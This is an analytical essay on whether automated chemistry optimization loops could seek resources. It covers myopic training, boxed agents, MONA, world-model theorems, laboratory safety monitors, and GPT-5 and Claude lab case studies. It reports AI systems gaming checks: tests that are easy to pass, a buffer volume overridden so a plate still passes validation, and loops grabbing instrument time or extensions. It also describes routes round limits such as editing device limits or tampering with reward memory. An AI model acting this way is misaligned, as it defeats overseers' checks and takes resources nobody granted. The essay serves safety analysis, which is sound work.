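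Learners trained in the ordinary way almost never failed either test. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training. It trains many learners side by side, replaces the worst 20% at regular intervals with copies of the best 20%, and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. With large populations, the learners often failed, even though the reward and discount factor were unchanged. The outer loop kept whichever learners scored well, including those that scored well because they had cooperated in the previous round.

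Further experiments separated two causes of the failures. The first is that the outer loop evaluates learners over a longer period than the one they optimize for. With a different outer loop, which rewards the total over an interval, cooperation appeared only if the interval was longer than one step. The second is a correlation. An agent that usually cooperates has usually just cooperated, so cooperating tends to coincide with good rewards, and the agent may attribute those rewards to its current move. This can happen without an outer loop. Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a running estimate of how good each action is, cooperated 80 to 90% of the time in three out of five runs, although its discount factor was zero.

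Their remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so another learner gets the benefit of its investment. In the small tests this reduced cooperation to nearly the normal level, except with small populations and very short intervals, where cooperation still reached 20%. The remedy did not work well in a larger simulation of a news recommender, where population-based training produced more accurate predictions and also changed the simulated readers' interests faster and further. The extra change appeared only among learners that were more than 60% accurate, which suggests that weak learners could not exploit the opportunity.

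A laboratory can have an outer loop without anyone calling it that. Suppose a company runs 20 campaigns, each with a slightly different version of its software, and operators extend any campaign that looks promising after ten experiments. The company then replaces the four worst versions with copies of the four best. A version that happens to make strong early choices gets more experiments, finishes with a better recipe and gets copied, although its formula still counts only the next result. After many rounds, the company may have software that is good at getting extensions. Context swapping would give each extension to a different campaign, chosen at random.

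I would not expect this to go far with a Gaussian process. Krueger and colleagues stress that their outer loop has more control than most, because it copies everything a learner has learned, repeatedly during training. An outer loop that tunes only a kernel and one or two constants has far less control. A company that selected among versions of a large neural network would have more reason to worry. In either case, a discount factor of 0 in the settings does not establish that the selected system behaves myopically. Somebody has to test that, for example with the two opposite extension rules described earlier.

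### The agent in the sealed room

A less severe limit than γ = 0 lets an agent plan freely, but only up to a fixed end. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) design such an agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*. The computer is in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. When the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends automatically, and any remaining steps get a reward of zero. The operator can leave only after that.

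The agent maximizes the reward of the current episode, which is settled by the time the operator leaves and the agent can affect the outside world. A plan to gain power outside would therefore not increase its reward, however clever the agent is. The agent still has a motive to influence what happens inside the room. If the operator asks for the solution to a problem, the agent has an incentive to give a convincing answer, and it will give a correct one only to the extent that the operator can tell whether it is correct.

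The operator leaves with the agent's ideas, so the agent may still change the world a great deal, but the design removes a reason for it to do so on purpose. Krueger and colleagues likewise say of their own work that hiding an incentive does not prohibit the behaviour, which can still occur incidentally.

Cohen and colleagues describe two remaining problems in this paper and in its longer journal version, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021). First, the agent has to learn how the world works, so it may initially believe, wrongly, that outside events affect its reward. Second, its reward sits in a memory cell, which somebody could alter. The agent might come to believe that its reward is whatever the computer has stored, rather than whatever the operator gave. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both beliefs fit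 the evidence equally well. An agent that believes its reward is the stored value could try to trick the operator into starting something outside that later changes the memory cell.

They make the agent prefer models of the world that need little memory during an episode. A model in which the outside world stands still while the door is shut needs less memory than one that tracks outside events. Each extra unit of memory multiplies a model's prior weight by a constant β below one. A model that needs ten extra units therefore starts with about a thousandth of the weight it would otherwise have if β = 0.5, and a ten-billionth if β = 0.1.

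They prove that, as β approaches zero, the probability approaches one that the agent eventually settles for good on models in which its actions cannot earn it reward by way of the outside world. The proof rests on several assumptions:

- The true description of the world is among the models that the agent considers. This makes the set of models so vast that the agent could never run in practice, as they readily admit.
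- Any sufficiently accurate model that links reward to outside events takes more memory than the true one. They offer some evidence, which is that good game-playing programs use more memory in larger environments, but call it a proof of concept.
- Nobody has tampered with the computer that runs the algorithm.

Because the claim holds only "eventually", it also doesn't cover the early episodes. A human mentor chooses the actions in episodes where the agent explores, and these episodes become rarer over time.

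A closed-loop laboratory gets much of this protection easily. The agent's only actions are recipes, so it cannot tell its operator anything persuasive. If each experiment is a separate episode, the score is final once the chromatograph measures the yield. If the whole campaign were one episode, the agent could choose experiments for the information they provide, which chemists want, and would still have no reason to prepare for the next campaign. If the agent is given a wider range of actions, the end of the campaign limits which of them are useful to it. In a two-week campaign, it has no use for a purchasing account if deliveries take three weeks, but it could still use access to the chromatograph's settings to raise its measured yields.

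### Foresight from a person

A myopic loop, which plans only one step ahead, misses experiments whose benefits come later, as the test reaction showed. In *MONA* (2025), short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, Farquhar and colleagues try to recover some of those benefits without giving the system a long horizon of its own. Ordinary reinforcement learning passes a reward at the end of a task back to the earlier steps, so a system can learn to use an early step to set up a later cheat. MONA trains each step only on its immediate reward, which includes an overseer's opinion of how useful the step will be later.

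Researchers tested MONA in three settings, two with language models and one in a grid world where an agent could interfere with a camera. In one language-model setting, the model writes tests for a program and then writes the program, and under ordinary training it can learn to write tests that are easy to pass. MONA prevented such multi-step cheating even though the overseer could not detect it, and it used no information that ordinary training lacked. The researchers built these settings so that a multi-step cheat was available, which makes the comparison clear but gives little evidence of how often the problem arises elsewhere.

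In the three-ligand example, a chemist could see that the test reaction would identify the good ligand and give the test a bonus of 12 points. A loop that still looks only one step ahead would then run the test, since 12 is more than 6, and go on to gain 18 points. The option that adds experiments would get a bonus only if the chemist wanted the campaign extended. Because the loop relies on the chemist to look further ahead, it would miss a useful preparatory experiment whose purpose no chemist recognized. A chemist who gave a bonus to every experiment that had led to extensions in the past would also teach the loop to seek extensions.

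## Is the loop safe because its model of the world is small?

A chemist can see that a preparatory experiment or a purchase will help later because she understands more of the laboratory than what is in the flask. The loop's surrogate model only relates settings to a predicted measurement, and it has no variable for people, money, the network or the loop itself. According to the third explanation, the loop never seeks resources because an algorithm can't plan to gain something that its model doesn't represent.

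### What "buy more reagent" would have to be

In the running example, the surrogate's input can be a row of 22 numbers. Twenty are plain codes for the ligands, bases and solvents, and the other two are the temperature and the concentration. The surrogate outputs a predicted yield and its uncertainty. It otherwise contains only past results and a few constants in the kernel.

Suppose the bottle of base has aged, and a fresh one would raise every later yield by 10 points. The algorithm could buy one only if somebody added "buy" as an option, say as a 23rd number. The loop might then buy a bottle during its initial random experiments. That experiment yields 0%, so the model predicts low yields for buying. The next recipes yield 10 points more than expected, but the model attributes the gain to those recipes because it has no variable for the state of the bottle. The loop therefore learns not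 to buy again, even though the purchase raised its yields.

To calculate that buying is useful, the algorithm would need a variable for the bottle, a prediction of how buying changes it, and a decision rule that looks more than one experiment ahead. The previous section covered the last of these, foresight. The other two belong to the model, and without them even a far-sighted planner would calculate no benefit from buying.

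### Strategic awareness

The loop's model of the world lacks what Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, calls strategic awareness. He defines agentic planning as using a model of the world to choose and carry out plans that serve the system's objectives. A system that plans this way has strategic awareness if its model is broad and accurate enough to represent the effects of gaining and keeping power over people and the environment. Roughly, it could answer "what would happen if I had access to more computing power?" about as well as a person could.

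The Go program AlphaGo counts as a planner in this sense but lacks strategic awareness, because its models cover only the Go board. Carlsmith thinks self-driving cars lack it too, though he says he hasn't investigated them. Thermostats don't plan. The laboratory loop seems closest to AlphaGo, because it uses a model to choose the action that scores best, and that model covers only the table of 1,728 recipes. The loop plans only one experiment ahead, but Carlsmith allows for planning that aims at a single action.

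A broad model isn't sufficient either. Carlsmith notes that a language model with a sophisticated picture of the world would still have to use that picture to make its plans. He introduces the definition to pick out the systems to which arguments about the usefulness of power apply, and it does that well. If a system can't represent having more computing power, its usefulness can't influence the system's choices. But this reasoning covers only power that a system seeks because it expects to benefit, and he leaves aside systems that cause harm without seeking power.

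### Must a competent agent have a model of the world?

A small model would be poor protection if every good optimizer had to acquire a large one. The good regulator theorem of 1970 establishes only that the best controller can be a fixed function of the system's state, although it is often taken to show something like that requirement, that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it. The function may give the same answer in every state, so by this standard a notebook entry that reads "always run recipe 900" could count as a model of the chemistry.

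Two newer theorems make stronger claims. Both use "world model" to mean something that predicts what follows from a change or an action. The term is ambiguous, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out, and has also covered video generators and learned simulators.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, consider an agent that makes one decision to maximize a utility after being told how its environment has changed, for example that a variable has been fixed at some value or had noise added to it. If the agent makes the best decision after every possible change, an observer can reconstruct from its decisions alone the causes and probabilities of everything that influences the utility. If its decisions are slightly worse than optimal, the errors in the reconstruction grow in proportion to how much worse they are. There are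 rare exceptions, such as a variable that affects the spread of an outcome but not its average. In one of their examples, a doctor moves to a ward where every patient has had a particular treatment. To make good decisions there without trial and error, the doctor must already understand how the treatment affects the diseases and their symptoms.

A loop that worked like this doctor would receive the message that the solvent has absorbed water and immediately name the best recipe for wet solvent. The ordinary loop has no input for such a message. It adapts by running more experiments, and Richens and Everitt deliberately exclude adaptation through retraining. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to agents whose actions affect their environment, such as a robot in an industrial plant, but still requires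 the agent to cope with the changes.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, vary the goal instead of the environment. Their agent takes a goal as an input, and the goal may consist of several steps in order, or offer a choice between such sequences. The number of steps is the goal's depth, n. If the agent's chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, an observer can estimate the probability P of any transition in the environment, with an error of at most

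√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The observer can obtain the estimate from the agent's choices, without inspecting its internals. Suppose a capable planner has to run one recipe ten times and choose a goal beforehand, either that at most k of the runs beat 72% or that more than k do. If the planner picks "more than k" for every k up to 6 and "at most k" from 7 onward, the recipe probably beats 72% about seven times in ten.

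The guarantee is loose for short goals. With P = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the error can be as large as 22 percentage points at depth 11 and 7 points at depth 101. The guarantee is even looser for rare events, relative to their probability. If a recipe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of bursting its vessel, the error at depth 101 can be nearly five times that chance. A competent agent may therefore contain very little information about the accidents that matter most.

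| Theorem | What it assumes | Does a loop with one fixed task qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Richens and Everitt | The decision doesn't alter the parts of the environment that determine the utility | Roughly, if each recipe has its own well |
| Richens and Everitt | Some changes in the environment change the best decision | Yes, as when two ligands swap yields |
| Richens and Everitt | The agent decides well after every known change, without new data | No |
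| Richens and colleagues | The environment has finitely many states, stays the same over time and is fully visible, and the agent can get from any state to any other | Roughly, if the states are ranges of measured yield |
| Richens and colleagues | The agent succeeds at many different goals with two or more steps | No, it has one goal and looks one step ahead |

Richens and colleagues also prove a result for short-sighted agents, which are closer to the ordinary loop. If an agent is optimal only for goals that it must reach with its next action, its choices place no bound on the transition probabilities. They can reveal which recipe is best, but not whether it succeeds 70% of the time or 7%. Such an agent therefore doesn't need a world model. The loop has a small one anyway, because its surrogate predicts the yield of the next recipe, and the loop uses these predictions to save experiments.

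*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) widens the range of agents shown to need a model to include those that choose partly at random or see only part of their environment. It also shows that agents need a model even if they are competent at far fewer goals, though these goals still have many steps. Cifuentes works at Dovetail, the group that hopes to make optimizers safe by limiting their domain.

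Under these theorems, an ordinary loop can still have a small model of the world, but it is harder for a very robust optimizer to have one. Measured yield depends on the calibration of the chromatograph, the purity of each delivery and the care of the operator who loads the vials. An agent that kept choosing well through every disturbance to these would need a model of all of them, including the operator, even if its only objective was the yield of one product. Richens and Everitt also prove that an accurate causal model is enough to find good decisions for any other utility that depends on the same variables, without new data. A company that trained a yield optimizer to be extremely robust might therefore get a system that could pursue other goals equally well.

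### A larger model with the same recipes

We can find out how much the small model contributes to safety by enlarging it while keeping the 1,728 recipes the same. Enlarging it can mean adding parameters or having it cover more of the world.

TabPFN, a neural network for tables of data, has many more parameters than a Gaussian process but models little more of the world. According to *Benchmarking Tabular Foundation Models as Surrogates in Expensive Evolutionary Optimization* (2026), its developers trained it entirely on synthetic data sets, and it predicts new entries in a table without further training. In a memory circuit test in *Breaking the Tuning Barrier* (2026), its average error after about 100 samples was around 5%, compared with around 30% for a Gaussian process. *BOCoDe* (2026), a set of benchmarks for Bayesian optimization, swaps TabPFN into existing loops without changing anything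 else. The swap improves the loop's predictions about recipes, but the loop still has no variable for the bottle of base or the person who orders it.

A language model covers far more of the world. MacKnight, Regio and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained knowledge elevates large language models beyond traditional chemical reaction optimizers*, used one in place of both the surrogate and the acquisition function. They gave it the allowed settings, the objective and all earlier results, and asked it to analyse the trends, form a hypothesis, explain its reasoning and recommend the next experiment. They tested 18 language models and six versions of Bayesian optimization on six reaction datasets in which every result was already recorded, running 20 campaigns of 20 experiments for each method on each dataset.

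The better language models matched or beat Bayesian optimization on the five sets with a single objective, though random choice came close to 100% on one of these, so that set could hardly separate the methods. Their advantage was clearest where good recipes were scarce. They also did well on a set recent enough that it was probably not in their training data, which suggests they relied more on general chemical knowledge than on memorized answers. Bayesian optimization remained better on the sixth set, which required raising the yield of one product while lowering that of another.

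Hu, Chennakesavalu and Graff (2026), in *Frontier LLMs are effective batch optimizers*, ran a similar comparison with three more recent models from Anthropic. They used five standard mathematical test functions, each in its original form and in a disguised form with shuffled, flipped and stretched axes and a rescaled output. With 120 evaluations per run, the strongest model, Claude Opus 5, beat a Gaussian process with expected improvement on most of the ten tasks. Claude Opus 5 did worse on the disguised versions than on the originals, while the Gaussian process did equally well on both.

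The gap arose because the language model recognized, in its reasoning, which famous function it was facing and used what it remembered about the location of the best point. No surrogate fitted only to the campaign's results could do this, because those results don't include the function's name. This is a small, harmless example of a system working out facts about its situation that nobody gave it. On a second test, designing molecules with 210 evaluations, Hu and colleagues found that Opus 5 roughly equalled a specialist model trained on drug-like molecules. The best method, which also used a language model but with more supporting software, scored clearly higher.

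Neither study looked at safety, but their designs show that if the robot still accepts only the 1,728 recipes, the worst possible experiment stays the same while three other things change.

A Gaussian process can choose only from the list, because the software scores nothing else. A language model writes its choice, and MacKnight and colleagues found that it sometimes wrote one that wasn't allowed, even though they had set up the interface to enforce the list. These invalid choices had no entry in their tables, so they could do no harm. The study recorded them as missing results and counted them against the budget. In a working laboratory, a separate check between the model and the robot has to reject them.

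A language model can also use chemical knowledge that the campaign hasn't produced. If someone reversed the objective and asked for the most toxic gas, a loop that opens with five random recipes would have a 0.3% chance of including the worst one. A model trained on the chemical literature might propose it in the first batch. The same knowledge could let the model flag a dangerous combination that a Gaussian process would run.

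The change most relevant to resource-seeking is that a larger model can take the operator's decisions into account. In the earlier example, a tenth result above 60% earns the campaign 50 more experiments. None of the surrogate's 22 inputs refers to this rule, but a language model that reads the operator's messages can learn about it, and the prompts that Hu and colleagues wrote already include the remaining budget. To get the extension, the model only has to save a reliable, allowed recipe for the tenth experiment. So wherever people's decisions depend on the results, a larger model can give a loop a way to seek resources that the recipe list doesn't block. Whether a language model would do this is an open question, and the test with two opposite extension rules would be an easy way to find out.

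### A small model with open-ended actions

Suppose the loop still uses a Gaussian process but can now run any of 200 scripts on the laboratory's computers before each experiment. The model represents each script only as a number. Script 17 moves the loop's samples to the front of the queue for a chromatograph shared with another team. The product decays while it waits, so a recipe that used to measure 72% now measures 85%. The loop tries script 17 by chance, records a gain of 13 points and keeps using it.

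The loop has acquired more machine time than anyone assigned to it, which meets the first section's definition of resource acquisition. It has no variable for the queue or the other team, and it didn't need one, because the consequences of its choices played out in the real laboratory and it selects on real outcomes. The roboticist Rodney Brooks made a similar point in 1991 when he proposed, as Richens and colleagues recall, that the world is its own best model. The circuits that picked up radio signals from nearby computers arose in much the same way.

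A small model does make long schemes unlikely. Suppose each experiment can run four scripts in a row, chosen from 200, and only one of the 1.6 billion possible sequences gives the loop control of the instrument. If getting three scripts right gives no more benefit than getting none right, a loop with 50 experiments has almost no chance of finding the full sequence. A planner that understood the scripts could write it down at once. But if each correct script raises the reading by a few points, the loop can find them one at a time in at most 800 tries. The protection therefore depends on whether each step toward the harmful outcome raises the reading on its own, which people may not know beforehand. An outer process that copies successful versions of the software can also allow many more tries, as in the experiments by Krueger and colleagues.

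A small model can also make the loop less safe. A system that modeled what the queue was for could leave the other team's samples alone, or ask first. The Gaussian process can't, because it could detect harm only as a lower yield. A small model protects well against harm that requires planning, but poorly against harm that the system can cause by accident and that raises its score.

### Can anyone check that a model is small?

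It is easy to check whether a Gaussian process models the operator, because its inputs, constants and stored results fit in a short file that a chemist can read in full. If none of the inputs refers to the operator, the model does not represent the operator.

Nobody can read the weights of a large neural network in this way, so people might study its choices instead. Richens and colleagues' proof uses a method that recovers a world model from an agent's behaviour. They tested the method on agents trained in small random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no useful guarantee, yet the recovered probabilities were still accurate on average. A model recovered like this is good evidence that the agent has learned about its environment.

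Failing to recover a world model from an agent is much weaker evidence about what it has learned than recovering one. An agent may have learned a great deal but plan badly, and the method then underestimates what it has learned, as its developers acknowledge. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), a paper on the related problem of getting agents to reveal what they know, avoids this complication by assuming that agents make optimal use of their world models, which real systems often don't.

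Short-sighted systems are even harder to test, because their choices can be perfect without revealing anything about the probabilities behind them. If a chemist tells a language model to pick only the best next recipe, its 50 recipe numbers may look just like those of a Gaussian process. The campaign record then gives no reason to think one system has a much broader model than the other.

Researchers can also train a probe, a second, simpler model that predicts a chosen fact from the network's internal activity. A probe can find knowledge that doesn't affect the network's behaviour. But researchers usually have to choose which facts to look for, and a poor probe may miss a fact that the network does represent, such as the operator being on holiday. When a probe succeeds, it can be unclear how much of the knowledge was in the network and how much the probe learned during its own training.

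The training data are a better guide. If the developers' account of its training is accurate, a network that has seen only synthetic tables has had no opportunity to learn about budgets or operators. A network trained on years of a laboratory's own records is a harder case, because those records may include who ran each experiment, when it ran and which campaigns got extensions. If these columns slightly improve its yield predictions, the model will use them. The laboratory can delete such columns before training, but if the time of day remains, it may still reveal who was on shift.

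## Which protection is lost first when a laboratory is extended?

When a company trains its surrogate model on years of laboratory records, it enlarges the model but leaves the recipes and the objective unchanged. Most extensions, like this one, are made for practical reasons and weaken some protections but not others. The table lists six changes to the arylation loop, each made separately to the original 1,728 recipes. The objective has no column because it is measured yield in every case.

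| Extension | Action space | Do experiments stand alone? | Is the model small? | Can people check every allowed output? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth solvent | 2,160 recipes | Yes | Yes | Yes, 432 new recipes |
| Any temperature within a range | Restricted, but infinitely many recipes | Yes | Yes | No, only rules or samples |
| Three recipes in a row in one vessel | About 5.2 billion sequences | No | Yes | Not in practice |
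| A shared instrument and a schedule | Also includes when to run | No | Yes | Only if fixed rules run the queue |
| Power to order materials or change device limits | Open-ended | No | Yes | No |
| A planner that writes protocols as text or code | Open-ended | No | No | No |

The first protection lost is people's ability to check every output. It is already gone in the second row, where experiments still stand alone and the model is still small.

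### New ingredients and continuous ranges

A fifth solvent adds 432 recipes. The chemists can check these without rechecking the old ones, and the surrogate model needs only one more input, its 23rd.

Letting the temperature take any value creates too many recipes for the chemists to approve one by one. Whole degrees across a 30-degree range already give 31 temperatures and 17,856 recipes, and allowing 100 concentrations as well gives 595,200. If the settings are continuous, the action space is still restricted, but the chemists can only approve rules, for example that the robot may not heat a mixture above the boiling point of its solvent.

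### Sequences of operations

If the robot may run three recipes one after another in the same vessel, there are 1,728³, or about 5.2 billion, possible sequences. A program that checked one per second would take about 164 years to check them all.

How many sequences of recipes need checking depends on whether the experiments are independent. If the robot takes a fresh vial each time, the first recipe cannot affect the second, and chemists who have checked the 1,728 recipes have also covered every sequence, apart from running totals such as waste. If the leftovers of one recipe affect only the next, about 3 million ordered pairs need checking. A laboratory that gives up independence to run multi-stage syntheses therefore loses much of the protection that its list of recipes provided.

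The order of steps within a single recipe also matters. If the loop may choose the order in which the robot adds five components, each recipe has 120 versions and the list grows to 207,360. The speed of addition matters too. In an example from *Safe-SDL* (2026), a safety framework for AI-driven laboratories, a planner proposes adding all the catalyst at once. A simulation predicts a spike of 300 °C, the software rejects the command, and the planner then proposes adding the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes. *Safe-SDL* calls this a documented case but doesn't name the reaction, and it leaves empirical results from deployment to a later version. The example explains the checks well, but it is weak evidence that they work.

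### Checking each output before it runs

When people cannot check every allowed output beforehand, software can still check each proposed one. The rule checkers and safe optimizers described earlier do this for robot commands and for single settings. *Safe-SDL* is concerned with a broader problem, which is that a command can be correct in form and still be physically dangerous. Its protocol takes each command through six steps:

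1. Log the request.
2. Lock the equipment it needs and record the equipment's present state.
3. Simulate the whole change, including the states in between.
4. Test the simulation against the safety limits.
5. Carry out the command while sensors watch for deviations.
6. Confirm that the equipment reached the intended state.

A control barrier function is a further safeguard that works while the equipment is running. It caps how fast the system can approach a limit, in proportion to the remaining margin. Suppose the limit is 120 °C and the constant of proportionality is 0.1 per minute. At 110 °C the heater may raise the temperature by at most 1 degree per minute, and at 118 °C by at most 0.2. If the planner sets a rate of 5 degrees per minute at 110 °C, the controller reduces it to 1, the nearest rate that satisfies the condition. This works only if the controls are strong enough. If the reaction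 heats the mixture by 3 degrees per minute and the cooler can remove only 2, no command will keep the temperature below the limit.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable*, a proposal of October 2026 with several of the same authors, plan for laboratories with two types of action. One is a path for a robot arm. The other is a typed call to an instrument, such as "heater, set, 80 °C, one hour". Nobody can list all the possible arm paths, so a monitor would have to watch the movement as it happens. It would calculate a margin for temperature, contact force and clearance, divide each by a fixed scale, and take the smallest:

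margin = min( (temperature limit − temperature) / s₁, (force limit − force) / s₂, (clearance − minimum clearance) / s₃ )

Suppose the temperature is 140 °C with a limit of 150 °C and a scale of 20, the force is 14 newtons with a limit of 20 and a scale of 20, and the clearance is 6 cm with a minimum of 5 and a scale of 10. Dividing each quantity's distance from its limit by its scale gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, and the margin is the smallest of these, 0.1. If the laboratory requires a margin of at least 0.2, the monitor stops the action even though all three quantities are still within their limits.

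Zhang and colleagues would also log each action as a series of linked events, from the proposal through the safety decision to the device's response. An auditor could then tell a bad proposal that the software blocked from a good one that a device failed to carry out.

So far, Zhang and colleagues have built only a control engine, adapters for different devices and a database that records commands and device events. They have not trained the model that would propose the actions, and they have no benchmark results, tests on other hardware or safety statistics. They acknowledge this and treat the expected benefits as hypotheses. Their monitor would also miss toxic gas, which it doesn't measure, and they rely on separate controls and human approval for chemical hazards outside the formula.

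### Shared equipment

When two teams share a chromatograph, the action space expands to include the time of each run. One team's closed loop can then delay the other team's experiments, and the loop's objective does not measure that effect.

*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory in which a language-model agent chose which of 28 wells to measure on a real instrument, to find the best oxidant for making a dye. The agent could not access the instrument directly. Software checked each request against the approved wells, method and number of injections, and requests ran in a first-in, first-out queue.

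The agent made 465 tool calls in the main campaign, and the software refused or deferred 12. Two conflicted with another session on the instrument, and one came when the queue was full. Six repeated an identical call or asked for a well that was already waiting. Two tried to create a campaign that already existed. The last came before the researcher had enabled the agent, so the agent posted its request in the project chat. Most look like ordinary mistakes, but without the checks some would have wasted injections or interfered with another user.

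A first-in, first-out queue stops the agent from jumping ahead, but not from monopolizing the instrument. The queue holds 20 runs, so at 15 minutes each, the run time Liu and colleagues assumed in their simulations, a full queue occupies the instrument for five hours. The limit on injections keeps the agent's total instrument time down.

### Power to order materials or change limits

In the same campaign, the researcher approved 20 injections, then about 20 minutes later asked for every well to be measured and raised the limit to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the change went directly into the campaign record, outside the approval step. Nothing went wrong, and the campaign used exactly 20 injections. But the limit was a number in a database, and any program with write permission could have changed it. Zhang and colleagues identify a similar weakness in their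 own log, which would need tamper-evident storage to withstand changes by privileged users.

The bound on the worst experiment assumes a fixed set of allowed outputs, so it no longer holds if one of those outputs can change the set. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a heater whose device description accepts target temperatures from 4 to 150 °C and any holding time of zero seconds or more. A request for 150 °C for a month would therefore pass. A person can quickly add a maximum holding time, but if the loop is allowed to edit the description, it could change that limit and the temperature range.

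Purchasing has a similar effect. With a catalogue of 1,000 reagents and at most one addition per recipe, the arylation loop would have over 1.7 million recipes, and the supplier could add more reagents at any time. The ordinary loop's short-sighted formula and small model still keep it from using this power, but an engineer who upgrades either may not know that.

### A planner that writes protocols

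King notes that a false sentence from a language model is only undesirable, while a wrong command can damage equipment or create a hazard. Letting a planner write protocols removes several protections at once, and only the wording of the objective stays the same.

Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) went furthest in this direction in *Self-Building Labs*. Their system, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, writes protocols and control code and develops skills for robot arms. In one demonstration it designed, printed and installed a missing vial holder. This changes the reachable set, because experiments can now use equipment that did not exist when people approved the laboratory.

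For a synthesis of quantum dots, the system wrote a protocol of 236 commands, ran it in a simulator and froze the file by recording its hash, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the file does. The laboratory's software then rejected any altered version, so during the run the laboratory in effect had a list of permitted protocols with one entry. A person can read 236 commands in under an hour, and the hash guarantees that the robot carries out those commands, but the reader may still miss a dangerous one.

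*From Prompts to Protocols* (2026) describes an agent that needs the user's approval for any operation that changes something in the laboratory, but runs read-only operations automatically. Approving 236 commands one by one, at ten seconds each, would take about 40 minutes, and few people would still be reading carefully at the end. Review would be easier if the protocol arrived with its parameters filled in and with its preconditions, safety authorization, rejected alternatives and errors attached, as *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) proposes. The agent in *From Prompts to Protocols* also receives validation errors so that it can correct its protocol. This is convenient, but it teaches the agent to pass the check, which does not always make the protocol safe.

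Bai and colleagues found that agents work too fast for continuous human inspection. They add that safeguards must not depend on the model refusing unsafe instructions, since tests on real robots show that GPT-6 Astra and other models follow such instructions. Their own safeguards include speed limits, force sensors and a separate control that lets people stop everything. But some of the rules come from an AI agent that looks for hazards in simulation, so the system helps write its own limits. *Safe-SDL* lists laboratories that modify themselves among its open problems.

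### GPT-5 in a fixed format

The most informative extension replaces the small model with a very large one and keeps the actions restricted. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, reports a case that comes close. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5, a general language model, to Ginkgo's automated laboratory in Boston to make a fluorescent protein at the lowest cost per gram. The reactions were cell-free, so the protein formed in a mixture of cell extract, DNA and chemicals instead of in living cells.

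GPT-5 could send the laboratory only a file describing a plate of 384 wells, with 78 mixtures in four copies each and a volume for every reagent. Ginkgo's staff wrote all the robot protocols. The DNA was the same in every mixture, so GPT-5 could choose how to make the protein but not which protein to make. It could choose the contents of 11 of the 20 µL in each well, and the rest was fixed. Even with ten reagents and steps of half a microlitre, that leaves about 65 million possible mixtures, so nobody could have checked them all.

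A validation program checked each file for layout, controls, number of copies, available reagents and allowed volumes. The team asked GPT-5 for twice as many designs as it needed because some failed, so at most about half can have failed. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), the program was there to keep out experiments that look plausible in writing but that the robots cannot carry out. Any safety it provided was therefore a by-product.

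Over six rounds, 480 plates passed the checks and ran, and two of them were flawed. In one, GPT-5 had overridden the required volume of a buffer to make room for other reagents, so the file looked correct but the wells received more than 20 µL. The team then changed the program to catch this. In the other, a unit conversion error left only glucose and ribose in every well, and the plate made no protein. Smith and colleagues describe both as hallucinations. The first is also a small example of an output that passed a check without meeting the check's purpose.

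The best mixture cost $422 per gram, compared with $698 for the previous record, and produced 27% more protein per litre. The $698 figure comes from another group's published results, so the two mixtures were not tested side by side. People also improved the DNA template and the cell extract during the work. Still, a 40% reduction is large, and GPT-5 clearly contributed to it.

The case is good evidence that a laboratory does not need a small model to be safe. GPT-5 has read about budgets, suppliers and laboratory managers, but this knowledge gave it no way to move the robots outside the format. The case cannot show how much of the safety came from the format and how much from the narrow objective, because both were in place. If someone had reversed the objective, GPT-5 would have designed expensive mixtures that made little of the same protein, 20 µL at a time. That would have wasted money,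 but the format would have limited the damage whatever the objective was.

However, GPT-5 also produced two outputs outside the format. It wrote notebook entries suggesting reagents that the laboratory did not have, and it ranked those reagents when the team asked. The team bought the ones that were commercially available and added them to the list, and several were in the best mixtures. People made every purchase, so GPT-5 did not acquire resources by itself, but a Gaussian process could not have suggested new reagents. The action space grew because people read GPT-5's suggestions and agreed with them.

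From the fourth round, the team also gave GPT-5 internet access, a computer and the validation program itself. The robots still accepted only plates, but GPT-5 could now do things the plate format didn't cover. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents showed at Hugging Face how far they can get with network access. The first three rounds, with 242 plates, are therefore the cleaner test of restricted actions. The record came only in the later rounds, but the better DNA and extract arrived at about the same time, so nobody can say how much the extra access contributed.

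All the authors are current or former employees of the two companies, which funded the work. They were trying to make protein more cheaply and were not looking for attempts to gain resources. The sample is also small for judging safety. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that a few demonstrations are not enough to estimate rare hazards. If none of the 480 plates caused harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 0.6% per plate.

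Liu and colleagues' campaign shows that a larger model can change the order of the search even when its outputs stay within limits. They replayed the stored measurements with Claude Opus 5 choosing the wells. With tight budgets, it usually reached the best well at about its seventh injection. In a single run with 28 injections, enough for every well, it worked through the plate in order and reached the best well at its 21st. Expected improvement has no input for the remaining budget, so it would make the same choices in both cases.

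### Questions for a reviewer

1. Would the worst allowed output be acceptable if someone reversed the objective? If so, the laboratory can rely on its restricted actions. To test them, someone can submit harmless violations, such as a plate with too much liquid. The protection has failed if any of them runs.
2. Who or what can change the list, the device limits and the budget? It has failed if a limit in the log differs from the last one that a person approved.
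3. What does the system produce besides experiments? Notebook entries and chat messages count. It has failed if a purchase, a permission or an extension can be traced to text that nobody had thought of as an output.
4. Do experiments stand alone? The same recipe can run after two different ones. They do not if the results differ by more than the usual scatter.
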